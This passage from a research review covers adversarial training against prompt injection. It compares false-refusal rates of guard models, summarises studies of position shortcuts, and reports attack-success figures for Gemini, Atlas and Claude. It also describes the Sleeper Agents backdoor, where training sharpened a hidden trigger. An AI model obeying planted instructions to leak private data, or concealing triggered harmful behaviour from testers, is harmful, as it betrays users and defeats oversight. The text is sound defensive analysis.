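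| System | Ordinary prompts | With trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 2.2 | 7.1 | – |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 0.7 | 12.4 | – |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 0.0 | 15.9 | – |
| Mistral, no defence | 0.9 | 2.7 | – |
| Mistral, StruQ | 11.0 | 15.0 | – |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |

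Li and colleagues wrote that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 points in both fine-tuned models and guard models. But their prompts contained three trigger words each, and in their results only ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard had increases that large. The largest increase among the fine-tuned models was 16 points, and Mistral with SecAlign had no increase. LakeraGuard flagged nearly half of the prompts even without the trigger words, so those words explain only a small part of its false alarms.

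The two papers also report conflicting results for LakeraGuard, a commercial product. Li and Liu found that it wrongly flagged 12% of the 339 sentences, or about 42. Even if all 42 errors had been among the 113 sentences with three trigger words, the error rate for those sentences would have been 37%, well below the later paper's figure of 58.5%. The product may have changed, or the researchers may have run it differently.

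### Telling instructions apart by their position

A language model usually receives a system message, which contains its operator's instructions, followed by text from the user. The operator's instructions have priority. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training against prompt injection teaches a model to distinguish the two sources or only to recognise attacks.

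Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples that taught it to prioritize the operator's instructions. They then tested it with system messages that told it to refuse certain requests, along with a sentence telling it to ignore those limits. The model should have kept refusing when the sentence came from the user, but there was good reason to comply when it was part of the operator's own message. The original model refused 100% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so it made almost no difference who had written the sentence. A test with attacks only in the user's text would have given the model a nearly perfect score without revealing this problem.

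To find out what cues models use, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3 on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the user's text could be read as an instruction but was meant to be treated as material to work on. The trained model did much better against attacks, but partly by recognising types of task. When the user's text asked for a grammar check, a common task in the training data, the model carried it out and ignored the operator. Adding examples with the operator's and user's texts swapped raised its success rate from 33% to 72% against attempts to take control of the model, and from 33% to 96% against one set of attempts to extract the system message.

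The retrained model also treated the beginning of the prompt as the operator's instruction. In one test, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50% when the researchers put general advice before the operator's main instruction. Putting the same kind of advice after the main instruction did much less harm in a similar test. Inserting meaningless tokens, or changing only the numbers that mark each token's position, also weakened the main instruction's effect, which shows that distance from the beginning was itself a cause.

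Training on examples with extra text at the beginning reduced the problem, but Wang and colleagues expected that developers who fixed shortcuts one at a time would keep finding new ones, much as Jo and Bengio had expected of image filters. Wang and colleagues proposed marking the boundary between the operator's text and the user's more clearly by adding a fixed gap d to the position numbers of the user's text. If the operator's text occupies positions 0 to 8, the user's text begins at d + 9 instead of 9. They reported that this made the model substantially better at separating the two sources.

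Llama-3 learned these shortcuts without being trained on any attacks, so adversarial training can't have caused them. Wang and colleagues blamed the prompt format, which marks the source of a text with only a few tokens at its start. A model trained on attacks in this format gets the same weak signal, which may be why the models Li and colleagues studied also relied on position.

### How Google trained Gemini against prompt injection

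Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used attacks found by automated search to train Gemini 2.5, a model that can use tools such as email and calendars. They built the training data in three steps:

1. They created varied conversations in which the model uses a tool and has access to invented private information.
2. They ran attack programs to find planted texts that made the model leak this information, and used the results to generate thousands more.
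3. For each successful attack, they produced a safe response that carried out the user's request and ignored the planted one.

They fine-tuned the model on these responses and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behaviour. They included attacks on the email tool in training but kept the calendar tool for testing.

In a test of 1,799 prompts with tools that were not in the training data, attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then ran the attack programs against Gemini 2.5 so that the attacks could adapt to it. The table gives the success rates of these adaptive attacks in per cent.

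| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

On average, the success rate fell by 47 percentage points. The training nearly stopped attacks made of random-looking text, even on the calendar tool, but attacks in ordinary language often still worked. TAP was almost as successful as before on the calendar. Perhaps the model learned to recognise strange text more than to distrust instructions in retrieved data. But Actor Critic also became much less successful on the calendar, so some of the protection against ordinary-language attacks carried over to a new tool.

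Shi and colleagues suggested that the remaining weakness might also exist because Gemini 2.5 is more capable than Gemini 2.0, since they had found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The researchers also used the same three attack programs for training and testing, and acknowledged that they could not quantify the protection against unknown attacks.

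Gemini 2.5's developers reported no noticeable loss of general ability, and presented this as evidence that adversarial training doesn't always make models worse. They had kept the safe responses close to what the model would normally write, to limit side effects. Gemini 2.5 also matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. But an overall score can miss narrow failures, such as refusing a harmless second question, so this result doesn't rule out the shortcuts that Li and colleagues found.

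In the hardest case, a simple warning protected the model better than the training did. When the researchers added an instruction after the retrieved text telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0's calendar. With both the training and the warning, it succeeded 6.2% of the time. However, such a warning can also stop users from sharing information when they want to, and Shi and colleagues thought it probably worked so well partly because their test was simple. They recommended adversarial training as one of several layers of defence.

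### Attackers that learn during training

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a method closer to the min-max objective. To protect the Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on a user's behalf, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker. According to ITPro, the attacker learns from its own successes and failures, and OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work best. TechInformed reports that OpenAI released an adversarially trained model after the attacker discovered a new class of attacks.

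Training against an adaptive attacker should make some shortcuts less useful. If the agent detects attacks only by the word "ignore", the attacker can learn to leave it out. But a search for successful attacks doesn't target harmless prompts that the agent wrongly refuses, so developers still need harmless examples that resemble attacks, such as those Li and Liu used. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

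Anthropic has published success rates for attacks on several versions of its Claude models. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic let an adaptive attacker make 100 attempts in each browser environment, and 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against the model alone, compared with 1.4% when additional safeguards were in place.

The success of malicious prompts depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, reports that none of 200 attempts worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts were independent, the chance without safeguards would pass 99.9% after 36 attempts. The much lower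 measured rate suggests that no attempt worked on some tasks, while others were easy to attack.

The figures for Opus 5, from July 2026, are much better. Anthropic found that, in its agent safety tests, the model improved most in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones users encounter, the true attack success rate could still be about 2%. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the same figures and gives rates of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

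These results show that developers can make models much harder to attack, but they don't show how much adversarial training contributed. Successive models also differ in their other training and in general ability, and some tests include external safeguards. When independent testers let attackers adapt or try repeatedly, attacks have generally succeeded far more often than in single attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack and 63% for 100.

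### When the training sharpens a hidden trigger

Adversarial training can also make a model depend more precisely on a superficial pattern. In the 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor that made them pursue a harmful goal when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour could survive several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their trigger better, so they hid the harmful behaviour more effectively.

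Suppose a model misbehaves when it sees a certain code word, and sometimes when it sees a similar word. An attack program that isn't given the code word may find only the similar ones. Training then penalises the model for misbehaving when it sees those words. The model can avoid the penalty either by never misbehaving or by misbehaving only when it sees the exact code word. Developers who test it without that word will see the same good behaviour in both cases.

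Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor themselves, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training produces hidden triggers or that adversarial training would create one. If the attack program had found the exact trigger, adversarial training would have penalised the harmful behaviour directly.
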